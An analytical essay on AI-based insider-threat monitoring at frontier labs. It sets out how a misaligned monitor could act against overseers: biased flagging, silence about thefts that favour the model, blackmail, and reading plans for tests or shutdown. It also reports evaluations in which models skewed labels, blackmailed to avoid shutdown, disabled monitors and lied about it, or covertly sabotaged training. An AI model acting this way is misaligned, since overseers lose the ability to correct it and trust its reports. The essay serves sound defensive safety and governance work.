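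People who strongly object to vetting don't apply for jobs that require it, or they leave. But a frontier lab that introduces monitoring imposes it on people who joined under different rules, many of them from universities where openness is normal. Stoycheff's experiment also suggests that people can accept surveillance and still speak less freely under it.

The lab's best reply to objections about monitoring is that theft also harms the thief's colleagues. Employees often own shares in the company, and someone who steals model weights can undo years of their safety work. An unsolved leak also makes everyone a suspect, so a monitor that quickly identified the right person could spare the others a search of their phones. But a monitor that picks the wrong person about 23 times out of 24 would cause more innocent staff to be searched.

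### From call centres to research labs

Researchers have done much of their fieldwork on monitoring in call centres, where managers count calls, set targets and give constant feedback. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring with feedback had a correlation of −0.31 with job satisfaction and 0.27 with stress, compared with −0.10 and −0.02 for monitoring without it. An insider-threat monitor runs in the background and gives most people no feedback for years. On that evidence, it should bother lab researchers less than call-centre monitoring bothers call-centre staff.

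Other findings suggest that researchers would mind more. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite studies in which the most intrinsically motivated workers reacted worst to monitoring, and people with high cognitive ability reacted worse than others to restrictions on when and how they worked. Frontier labs try to hire these people, and rivals are keen to hire them away. According to Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, an employer that lets staff manage themselves but keeps them under surveillance is likely to lose the benefits of that freedom, such as greater trust and less misconduct.

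A call centre records conversations with customers, while a lab's monitor might read private arguments between colleagues about whether a model is dangerous. The small average effects of monitoring on call-centre workers' satisfaction are almost no evidence of how lab staff would react to having those arguments read.

A lab could learn more about how monitoring affects morale and candour by introducing the monitor to randomly chosen teams first. It could then compare how many safety concerns each group raised, and ask an outside body to survey staff on their own devices. Teams talk to each other, so the groups wouldn't be fully separate, and a fall in reports might mean there was less to report. But the lab would have some evidence from its own researchers, and nobody seems to have published such evidence yet.

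## How a misaligned monitor could act against its overseers

A monitor built on one of a lab's own models reads the messages of the overseers who test and restrain those models. To act against them, a misaligned monitor would need access, a motive and an opportunity. The lab provides the access when it connects the monitor to staff records. The motive can be any tendency to favour outputs that lead to a particular result, such as the model staying in use, and it doesn't require feelings or a long-term plan. The opportunity depends on what the monitor can do. It might only set one label on a form, or it might also send emails and lock accounts.

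Nobody seems to have published a case of an insider-threat monitor acting against an overseer, or a test of whether one would. The evidence comes from AI systems that misbehaved while doing other work, some in real use and others in tests that researchers constructed. A few of the risks are supported only by argument.

### AI models and human insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that a model with privileged access poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff. Its best point is that official definitions of insider risk don't require malice, so a model can fit them whether or not it can intend anything. Google DeepMind already treats its own AI agents as potential insider threats when it plans its security, according to Axios (*Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, 2026).

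But "indistinguishable" goes too far, because the differences affect how a lab could catch a bad monitor:

| | Human insider | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of motive | Money, grievance, conscience, coercion | Training, instructions, text it reads |
| Access | Usually limited to a job, and often grows | Can cover everyone's records from the first day |
| Traces outside work | Spending, travel, contacts | None |
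| Deterrent | Dismissal or prison | Retraining or shutdown, which could itself supply a motive |
| Testing | Slow, and the person knows about it | Thousands of trials on exact copies |
| Spread of a fault | Usually one person | Every copy of the model |

*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) compares AI models with famous spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests, but he lived far beyond his means and a financial investigation helped expose him. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades, until a Russian source supplied evidence against him. A misaligned model has no bank account to examine and, unless an outsider controls it, no handler who might give it away. But a lab can pause a model, copy it and study its internal activity.

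The closest human parallel to a misaligned monitor is probably Kim Philby, who ran the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6 while spying for the Soviet Union. Besides stealing secrets, he helped shape what British intelligence believed about the Soviets and could see which suspicions were forming. An insider-threat monitor is in a similar position because it selects the records that human investigators look at.

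### Flagging overseers more often than other staff

A misaligned monitor could build a case against an overseer without inventing evidence. Overseers who test a lab's defences leave records of unusual activity every week, and the monitor could treat these as suspicious while giving other staff the benefit of the doubt. The alerts might lead the lab to suspend an overseer's access during an investigation, or make managers less willing to believe that person's warnings. The monitor could easily identify overseers from their job titles and messages.

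From outside, the bias would look like ordinary false alarms. Suppose a lab has 50 innocent overseers. At the monthly rate of 8 per cent assumed earlier for researchers, an unbiased monitor would flag four of them on average in each review. Suppose a biased monitor flags six. An unbiased one would also flag six or more by chance in about one review in five.

Over a year the gap grows to 72 alerts against 48, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the lab would recognise this as bias only if it knew that 8 per cent was the right rate, which is hard to know because overseers' work really is unusual.

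The only evidence for this risk is argument. Angdembay found that anomaly scores partly reflect who the worker is, so unequal treatment can arise without misalignment. Nobody seems to have tried giving a monitor identical records for two people and telling it that one of them is about to decide whether to retire the model.

### Staying silent about some insiders

Suppose an employee secretly removes a safety restriction from the next model, or copies the current one to servers that the lab can't switch off. A monitor that favours either result could classify the employee as innocent. It would need no tools to do this, because giving verdicts is already its job.

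OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents* describes using GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the company's AI agents. In a comment, a reader asked whether the model would "just decide not to snitch" if it started scheming (covertly pursuing its own ends).

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested something fairly close to this. It used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked other models whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the prompt added that the lab would use non-compliant transcripts to train this behaviour out of future models.

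| Model applying the label | Wrong when an honest label would discourage refusals | Wrong with that sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 22% |

When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would discourage refusals, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3 per cent. The transcripts were the same, so the task's difficulty can't explain the drop. In some cases the model also wrote the correct answer in its reasoning, then rejected it because of what the training would do.

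Four models from other developers made errors in 1 to 14 per cent of cases. These rates don't show that those models are safer monitors, because the team chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Another model might skew its labels on transcripts about other subjects.

The labels concerned an AI system's conduct rather than an employee's. A lab still can't rely on a monitor whose verdicts depend on what the lab will do with them, even though many people would sympathise with protecting a refusal to help with mass surveillance.

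A second test by the same team suggests that a model might treat leakers differently depending on their cause. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was overstating a new model's safety. After managers told it to drop the matter, it gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped word a message to outside researchers. Models seldom sent confidential material out themselves. In 20 runs for each of 13 models, Opus 4.7 did so three times, six others once each, and the remaining six never. Still, a monitor with Opus 4.5's tendency could ignore a leak that served a cause it favoured and report one that didn't.

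Deployed agents have also weakened the monitoring meant to catch misaligned behaviour. OpenAI disclosed two such cases in October 2026, both from internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that an agent using GPT-6 Astra had removed a monitor from a program and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

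The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. The company did not class the two incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes on with a task too stubbornly, but that it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

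These were coding agents rather than monitors. They show that a deployed model will sometimes silence alerts, but not that it will do so to protect itself. The false denial is more worrying, although models also misreport their own work by mistake. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but a model can improve a lot on average and still occasionally behave this way.

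In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is good evidence that models don't inevitably undermine monitoring when they have the chance, but it covers only one model in Google's tests, none of which involved judging staff.

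The same post shows why relying on a model's written reasoning is risky. In one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts that it discussed in its reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11 to 36 per cent. A monitor's explanation could likewise look innocent because training had removed the incriminating part.

A monitor that selectively failed to report certain kinds of theft would leave almost no evidence visible to an outsider. If a lab stages 20 thefts to measure the monitor's recall and none is of a kind the monitor ignores, the omission won't lower the monitor's score.

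### Using private knowledge as leverage

A monitor that reads everyone's messages will come across affairs, illnesses, debts and secret job interviews. To use this information as leverage over an employee, it would also need a way to reach them, such as sending messages or writing other text that they will see.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether a model would act against its overseers. The researchers gave a model control of a fictional company's email account and a harmless business goal. The model could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It could send messages without anyone's approval, and the researchers deliberately left it few ways to prevent the shutdown other than blackmail.

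The test covered 16 models from several developers, and most of them attempted blackmail at least some of the time. These are rates from 100 runs of each model:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Earlier in 2025, Martin and Mercer had thought it unlikely that a model would become hostile solely because someone was about to decommission it, since current models aren't self-aware. The experiments count against that prediction, but they don't necessarily show that models are self-aware. According to Graves, Anthropic's explanation is that the model had learned from stories about AI systems resisting shutdown. A model could follow such a story and threaten Kyle without being self-aware.

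Newer models do much better on this test. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but Lynch and colleagues note that the rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test, though 7 per cent is still far below the earlier rates.

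The same paper mentions a related incident from real use. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, rejected code submitted by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. It used public pressure and did not threaten to reveal a secret, so the evidence for blackmail comes only from constructed tests.

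If a monitor at a lab threatened to reveal an overseer's secret, colleagues might only see the overseer cancel a test or approve a model without a convincing reason. The overseer would have a strong motive to keep quiet, because reporting the threat could expose the secret.

### Learning what tests and shutdowns are planned

Overseers arrange their work in the same chats and calendars that the monitor reads. A misaligned model could learn when a test will take place, what it will cover and who wants to replace the model, then behave well until the test is over. It wouldn't need to remember the plans from earlier, because the message about the test could be among the records it is reading.

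Even an honest monitor could spoil a test by reading the plans for it. If volunteers use Slack to arrange a staged theft of dummy files, the monitor may flag them because it read their messages rather than because it detected the theft. The lab would then overestimate the monitor's recall.

In one of the 2026 tests by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI lab. It read in workplace chats that its colleagues had overruled its objections to a training experiment and scheduled the run for that evening. It secretly altered the run so that the planned change had no effect, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions.

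Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once. The other ten models never concealed one in 200 runs, although most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly. In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro read that an upcoming review might limit its autonomy and later took unauthorised actions under a forged approval.

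Constructed tests provide fairly direct evidence that a model can learn about plans from staff messages and secretly act on them, though they don't show that most models do. In deployment, this failure would be hard to recognise because the model would have passed the lab's tests.

### Making staff wary of writing about the model's faults

Staff may hold back written criticism of a model simply because that model, or a closely related one, reads what they write. A misaligned monitor could make this worse by raising alerts about people soon after they criticise it. A few such alerts would be enough for staff to suspect a pattern.

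Managers would then see fewer written complaints and could easily conclude that the model had fewer faults. The lab would also lose dated notes about who first noticed a problem and what they saw, which investigators might need months later. Staff who moved the discussion to private apps could look suspicious for doing so.

Studies of government surveillance give some reason to expect this kind of silence, but the risk from a monitor at a frontier lab is supported only by argument. It may still be one of the more likely risks, because it can happen even if the monitor works perfectly.

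### When an outsider takes over the monitor

Someone who gained control of the monitor could learn which employees have access to the model weights, who is unhappy and who is already under suspicion. They could also suppress alerts about an accomplice or cast suspicion on someone else. Martin and Mercer point out that a subverted AI system could study activity inside an organisation and advise its handlers on whom to deceive and how.

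Hidden instructions and poisoned training data are two possible ways to turn a staff monitor against its overseers. The monitor is particularly exposed to hidden instructions because it reads text from outside the company. Anyone can email an employee, and a language model may treat part of an email as an instruction.

Researchers have shown that this can happen to workplace AI systems. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. A single email could have made Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers, so the evidence for workplace assistants comes from constructed tests. Insider-threat monitors share the weakness, but the case that they could be exploited in the same way rests only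 on argument.

A lab might see only one sign of a takeover, such as the monitor failing to flag a thief or flagging an innocent person several times. Either could also be an ordinary mistake.

### When managers turn it on critics

Managers can misuse a monitor that does exactly what they ask. They could have it search for whoever wrote an anonymous complaint, or look through a critic's messages until it finds a breach of policy. They already have access and can authorise the search themselves.

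This risk has the strongest evidence of the seven because employers have already used older tools this way. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the US Food and Drug Administration had put monitoring software on the computers of five of its scientists, who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The software captured their emails to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The agency said it was investigating leaks of confidential information. A frontier lab would give the same reason, and it might be true.

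A language model might not refuse to help with such a search. In one constructed test described by Lynch and colleagues, a board member asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for help winning a colleague's vote. The model found a confidential personnel note about the colleague and drafted a veiled threat based on it, although the note's rules forbade using it this way.

One test measured whether models would alter company records to hide a founder's suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Whether a manager can use a monitor to rewrite evidence may therefore depend heavily on which model it runs on.

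### Are the tests too contrived?

Researchers built these scenarios to produce bad behaviour. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models. A lab therefore can't use Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 covert interventions in 20 runs to estimate how often Gemini would do this in ordinary work.

The wording of a prompt can also strongly affect a model's behavior. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests of whether Google's coding agents would undermine their own safeguards, partly using real internal code. A reader's comment on the paper notes that removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the prompt reduced sabotage. If a model misbehaves mainly when a prompt sounds like science fiction, a routine instruction to review login records should be safer.

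But artificial tests can also hide misbehaviour. In one version of Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, compared with about 7 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't show this pattern. It concealed its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suspected a test and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't mention one, though there were too few runs to show a difference.

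OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access while it added safeguards. So the sceptics are right that the test rates are poor forecasts, but the true rates could be higher or lower.

### Does a narrow classifier have room to plot?

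A monitor that reads one record and returns one label can't send anyone a threat. If it also has no memory or tools, it has little chance of carrying out a multi-step plan. A detector like Google's Facade, which only scores how unusual it is for a person to access a particular file, has even less chance. These limits largely address the worry that a monitor could use what it reads as leverage, provided that its written explanations don't reach the people it reads about.

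A monitor could give biased verdicts without plotting, by favouring one outcome each time it faces a borderline case. The Claude models in the labelling experiment gave wrong answers in a single call, with a single label.

The experiment supports using narrow instructions. When Lynch and colleagues defined "non-compliant" precisely, Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86 to 7 per cent. It mostly declined to give a valid label instead, which would be inconvenient but visible. The other Claude models still gave wrong labels in 7 to 23 per cent of cases. Suspicious behaviour is also much harder to define than failure to follow an instruction.

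The experiment's prompt also described the consequences of the models' labels, which a lab's prompt normally wouldn't do. But a monitor that reads staff messages might learn them anyway. For example, if someone's calendar shows that they are leading next week's shutdown review, the monitor could easily predict how an alert about that person would affect the review.

### Would ordinary error do more harm?

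Ordinary error is more common than deliberate misconduct. Google DeepMind has used an AI system to check about a million of its coding agents' tasks. Most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness rather than hostile intent, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). OpenAI had earlier said of its own agents, "we have not seen evidence of motivations beyond the original task", as quoted in a comment on *How we monitor internal coding agents*.

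A rare failure can still matter more if it is bad enough. The lab in the earlier example had about 755 false alerts a year. At $5,000 each, they cost roughly $3.8 million. If the chance that a misaligned monitor does serious harm in a given year is q, and the harm costs C, the expected cost is q × C. The two costs are equal when:

C = $3.8 million / q

If q is 1 per cent, the harm would have to reach about $380 million, which seems possible if the monitor helped an unsafe model escape correction or let someone steal the weights. If q is one in 10,000, the harm would have to reach $38 billion, and ordinary error looks like the bigger problem. Nobody has a good estimate of q, and nobody can get one from the test results.

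The $5,000 covers only staff time, so the sceptics' case is stronger than it suggests. However, a lab learns about many ordinary errors when its investigators clear people, but it might never learn that a monitor had been protecting itself. The overseers most likely to notice would be the ones under investigation.

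## Limiting what the monitor may see, decide and do

A lab that makes theft harder has less need to read its staff's messages, so it makes sense to restrict access first and use the monitor for whatever the restrictions don't prevent. A lab can also limit the monitor itself, which protects overseers, but most of these limits make it somewhat worse at catching thieves.

### Making theft harder

Weights are easier to secure than most secrets because they are very large files that a lab can keep in a few places. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection. From level two upwards, labs keep the weights on servers and never on laptops. RAND also urged labs to have outsiders stage attacks and to authorise fewer people to access weights.

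Labs have adopted some of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic said that two people had to authorise access to its model weights and that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding them. It still didn't promise that its security standard at the time would stop sophisticated insiders. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI kept much of its technology on isolated computers and blocked internet connections unless somebody had approved them.

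A limit on outgoing data turns the size of the weights into a defence. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, which makes 2,000 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the whole model could leave in about 27 minutes. If only 10 gigabytes a day may leave the servers, the time becomes:

days = size of the weights / daily limit = 2,000 / 10 = 200

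A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need 50 days to take them out. The limit also has to apply to all accounts combined, because ten accounts with separate limits could take out the compressed copy in five days.

Two-person approval works best when the thief can't choose the second person. In the earlier example, 200 staff could copy the weights and two of them were malicious. If the system picks the approver at random, a thief has a 1 in 199 chance of getting the other thief. If staff pick their own approver, the two thieves can approve each other every time, and an honest friend may approve a request without checking it.

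| Insider act | Fewer people with access | Two-person approval | Limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights alone | Rules out most staff | Stops it if the approver checks | Slows it |
| Copying the weights with an accomplice | Leaves fewer possible pairs | Little help | Slows it |
| Secretly removing a safety restriction from a model | Rules out most staff | Stops it if the approver checks | No help |
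| Sending out a short document | Fewer people have it | Usually no help | No help |
| Explaining a training method from memory | Fewer people know it | No help | No help |
| Hiding a recorder in a meeting room | Little help | No help | No help |

The measures are weakest against the theft of ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels to the techniques that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways to steal such techniques, and notes that some techniques are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation or take in at a glance at a screen. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing secret work so that few people know all of it.

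Their levels still include monitoring. Level three, which is meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, includes user-behaviour analytics and data loss prevention, along with bans on removable drives and personal devices. Level four adds two-person access to the most sensitive ideas, searches of people leaving secure rooms and a duty to report relationships. By level five, the lab may need living quarters on site, and many researchers would probably rather have a model read their email than live there.

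The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the people whose work would be slowed most had little say. Levels one and two are much less contentious and consist mostly of ordinary good practice. A lab that hasn't reached them has a weak case for reading everyone's chats.

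### Which records the monitor reads

A lab can keep some records away from the monitor altogether. Medical files, messages to lawyers and reports to the whistleblowing channel rarely help to catch a thief, and they contain much of what a misaligned monitor or a vindictive manager could use against someone. But thieves can use these exclusions to avoid detection, so the lab should still log, for example, that someone sent 50 gigabytes to a lawyer's address, even if no software reads the contents.

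Emails from outside the lab could contain hidden instructions to the monitor. Withholding their text would keep those instructions from reaching it, but the monitor would also miss an approach from a foreign recruiter. A separate model with no other access could give each email a few labels from a fixed list, such as "job offer" or "request for documents", and pass only the labels to the monitor. Hidden instructions could still cause a wrong label, but using them to take control of the monitor would be much harder.

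Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access can reveal secrets to people who aren't authorised to know them. A monitor that reads every compartment is such a tool, and it gathers in one place the secrets that compartmentalisation is meant to keep separate.

A lab could run a separate copy of the monitor in each compartment and let only names, times and alerts pass between them. This would make some thefts harder to spot. In OrgForge-IT, the simulated company, part of the evidence that cleared Chris was a phone call from Jax. If they had worked in different compartments, the monitor could have made the connection only if the shared records included phone calls.

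### Whether it sees messages about testing models

Overseers need somewhere to plan tests and discuss a model's faults without that model, or a closely related one, reading what they write. A lab could give them a separate chat channel, calendar and document store, and have people or simpler software monitor those.

The obvious drawback is a blind spot around people who handle some of the lab's most sensitive material. A dishonest overseer would learn to discuss everything there. Logging file transfers and logins would catch some of this, and a small team could read the messages if the logs showed something specific. The team would cost more than a language model and have its own biases.

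The separation would also be incomplete, because the monitor could infer an upcoming test from a booking for a thousand processors or from three evaluators cancelling the same meeting. The lab could delay such records by a few weeks, but this would delay the monitor's alerts by as long.

The lab could also hide people's roles by replacing names with codes and job titles with broad groups, so that the monitor knows someone is a researcher but not that they decide whether to retire the model. Facade, Google's anomaly detector, depends on comparing people with similar jobs, so broader groups would mean more false alarms. A language model might still recognise an overseer from what they write about.

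### Which kind of software to use

The strongest model isn't necessarily the best monitor:

| Monitor | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical tool | Can't understand a message or predict what an alert will lead to | Misses leaks that only the words reveal |
| Older model from the same lab | Known record; the lab has had time to study it | More mistakes; may share its successor's tendencies |
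| The lab's newest model | Probably best at linking evidence | Least studied; overseers may still be deciding its future |
| Another developer's model | Less likely to favour this lab's models | May have faults of its own; using it remotely would expose staff records |

The case for an older model comes from research on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it's working against its developers. The idea is that a model too weak to plot can monitor a stronger one that might. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had the weaker GPT-3.5 look for hidden flaws in code written by GPT-4, and kept a small number of human checks for the most suspicious programs.

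That reasoning applies less well to the models a lab would choose now. In the labelling experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than newer Claude models but still gave wrong labels in most cases. A model also has to be fairly capable to avoid ordinary mistakes, and most of the models tested on OrgForge-IT wrongly suspected Chris.

A lab could use the simple tool to screen everyone and a language model to review only the people the tool ranks highest. The language model then can't choose whom to investigate, although it can still clear a guilty person. To catch that, analysts could read a sample of the cases the model dismissed. This would take staff time, and most of the people in those cases would be innocent.

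Pistillo and colleagues recommend that organisations test AI models with inside access in the settings where the models will work, monitor them continuously, and keep controls in place in case testing and monitoring both fail. They wrote this advice for the US government's own models, but it applies equally well to an AI monitor at a lab.

### Ranking cases or taking action

A monitor that only ranks cases can do less damage than one that locks accounts or writes to staff, but it is slower to stop a theft. At 10 gigabits a second, copying out the hypothetical model above would take less than half an hour, and quite possibly finish before an analyst had checked the alert.

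A fixed rule can stop such a transfer without relying on the monitor's judgement. It would hold any large movement of data from the weight servers, whoever started it, until two people approved it. The rule would interrupt some legitimate work, such as moving a model to a new data centre, and somebody would have to be on call at night.

If the lab does let the monitor act, it could limit the monitor to holding a transfer for an hour and leave people to decide whether to suspend anyone. If every alert triggered a hold, the earlier rate of about 755 false alerts a year would mean interrupting an innocent person about twice a day. For overseers, I would leave holds to the fixed rule, because an hour's delay could spoil a test. The monitor should never send messages to the people it watches.

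### Who sees alerts and who may search

An alert can damage someone's reputation even if the investigator later clears them, so few people should see it. Analysts could see only a code name at first and learn the real name after checking the records. An alert about an overseer could go to someone outside the chain of command for building models, perhaps a lawyer who reports to a board committee. That person would know less about which odd-looking downloads are routine, so they would take longer to check the alert.

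The rules for searching the monitor's records should be stricter than those for reading its alerts, because a search can target a person the company dislikes without evidence of theft. Each search should require a written reason and a second person's approval. A log should record who requested the search, who approved it and which records were opened. Neither the security team nor the monitor should be able to alter the log.

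This would slow an urgent investigation. The lab could allow an emergency search at once and have someone review it the next day. The lab also has to protect the log, because a thief could use it to see who is under suspicion.

An auditor could then look for searches for named employees that did not follow an alert. Some would be proper responses to tips. But if several were for people who had recently criticised management, the auditor would have reason to ask questions. The log can't stop a chief executive from approving an improper search, but it makes the search harder to deny.

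### What the law requires

Frontier labs have staff in several countries, so one monitor may have to meet different rules in each office:

| Place | Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General Data Protection Regulation | A legal basis, no more data than necessary, limits on fully automated decisions | May 2018 |
| EU | AI Act, banned practices | No inferring staff emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data, with narrow exceptions | February 2025 |
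| EU | AI Act, high-risk systems | Notice to workers, trained human oversight, logs kept for at least six months | December 2027 |
| New York | Electronic monitoring law | Written notice on hiring, which the employee acknowledges | May 2022 |
| California | Consumer Privacy Act | Notice of what the employer collects, and rights to see and correct it | January 2023 for staff data |
| California | Employment discrimination rules | No discriminatory automated decisions; records kept for four years | October 2025 |
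| California | Automated-decision rules | Notice, and an opt-out or a human appeal, for decisions such as dismissal | January 2027 |

The AI Act classes software that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, which probably includes insider-threat monitors. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on emotion recognition already applies, but it covers biometric data, so it doesn't stop a model from detecting that someone's Slack messages have become more negative.

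Data-protection rules already restrict a monitor more than the AI Act does. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because employees can't easily refuse, so a lab would usually have to show that its interest in security outweighs the intrusion. It would also have to assess the risks in writing before it started monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romanian courts had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private chats. Among other things, they hadn't properly examined whether he had received advance notice or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A lab that hasn't tried restricting access would struggle to show that a less intrusive method wouldn't work.

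The EU also gives people a right not to face significant decisions made by software alone, with some exceptions. Having a person sign off on the software's decision doesn't necessarily satisfy this requirement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could count as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a monitor's ranking if managers nearly always follow it.

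US federal law is looser. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts interception, but its exceptions usually let employers monitor their own systems, particularly when staff have consented.

California's new rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A lab's use of monitoring software falls outside them only if a human reviewer understands the software's output, weighs it with other information and has the power to reach a different decision. An analyst who approves 60 alerts in a morning may not meet that test. Separate rules require a risk assessment for software that draws conclusions about workers from systematic observation. A lab that started such monitoring after 1 January 2026 should have done the assessment first, and labs with older systems have until the end of 2027 to complete it.

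California's discrimination rules matter when a lab monitors its staff for espionage. A monitor that treats calls to relatives abroad as suspicious could flag people largely for their national origin, and the lab would still be responsible even though software did the flagging.

None of these laws is aimed at a monitor that is biased against overseers, because testing AI models is not a protected characteristic. They also don't specifically stop a model from reading the plans for its own shutdown, so a lab has to set both limits itself.

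### Auditing the monitor for bias

Suppose a lab has 150 innocent overseers and knows that its monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of comparable staff in each review. It should flag about three overseers by chance. For rare events like these, the Poisson formula gives the approximate chance of k or more flags when the expected number is 3:

P(k or more) = 1 − Σ (e⁻³ × 3ʲ / j!), for j = 0 to k − 1

| Overseers flagged | Chance of at least this many from an unbiased monitor |
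|---|---|
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 8 | 1.2% |
| 9 | 0.4% |

Nine flags would be hard to explain by chance, but six could plausibly be chance even though that is twice the expected number. If the auditor investigates only when the count reaches eight, a monitor that has doubled the rate at which it flags overseers would go undetected in about three out of four reviews.

More reviews would make the bias easier to detect. Over four reviews, an unbiased monitor would flag 12 overseers on average and the biased one 24. If the auditor investigates when the total reaches 21, the chance of investigating an unbiased monitor stays at about 1.2 per cent, while the chance of catching the bias rises from 26 to 76 per cent. But if the monitor keeps flagging the same people, the auditor learns little more from four reviews than from one.

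The 2 per cent is also open to argument, because overseers' work really is unusual. To avoid this problem, an auditor could give the monitor the same records twice, labelled once as an overseer's and once as another researcher's. Suppose that in 14 of 200 such pairs, the monitor flags one version but not the other, and that in 12 of those 14 it flags the overseer's. An unbiased monitor would be equally likely to flag either version, so it would flag the overseer's in 12 or more of the 14 only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

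A much smaller test using altered records gives much stronger evidence. The lab must save the monitor's exact version, instructions and inputs so that an auditor can reproduce its decisions. The altered records must look real, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Counting flags won't show whether a monitor is protecting people by not flagging them. To test for this, the auditor needs planted cases in which the theft or sabotage would benefit the model, such as an employee copying it to servers outside the lab's control. If the monitor catches ordinary thefts but misses these, it may be withholding flags rather than failing to detect the threat.

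### Who could do the audit

A board committee can require managers to hand over the search log, and OpenAI already has one, the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Such bodies could receive complaints about misuse by executives, but their members are unlikely to run 200 paired tests themselves and may depend on the same executives for information.

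Staff representatives would know more about which behaviour is normal. In Germany, if staff have elected a works council, it has a say before their employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour. Most American lab staff have no equivalent. A lab could let its staff elect a few colleagues to see totals, test results and the reasons for searches, with names removed, though people in a small team might still be identifiable.

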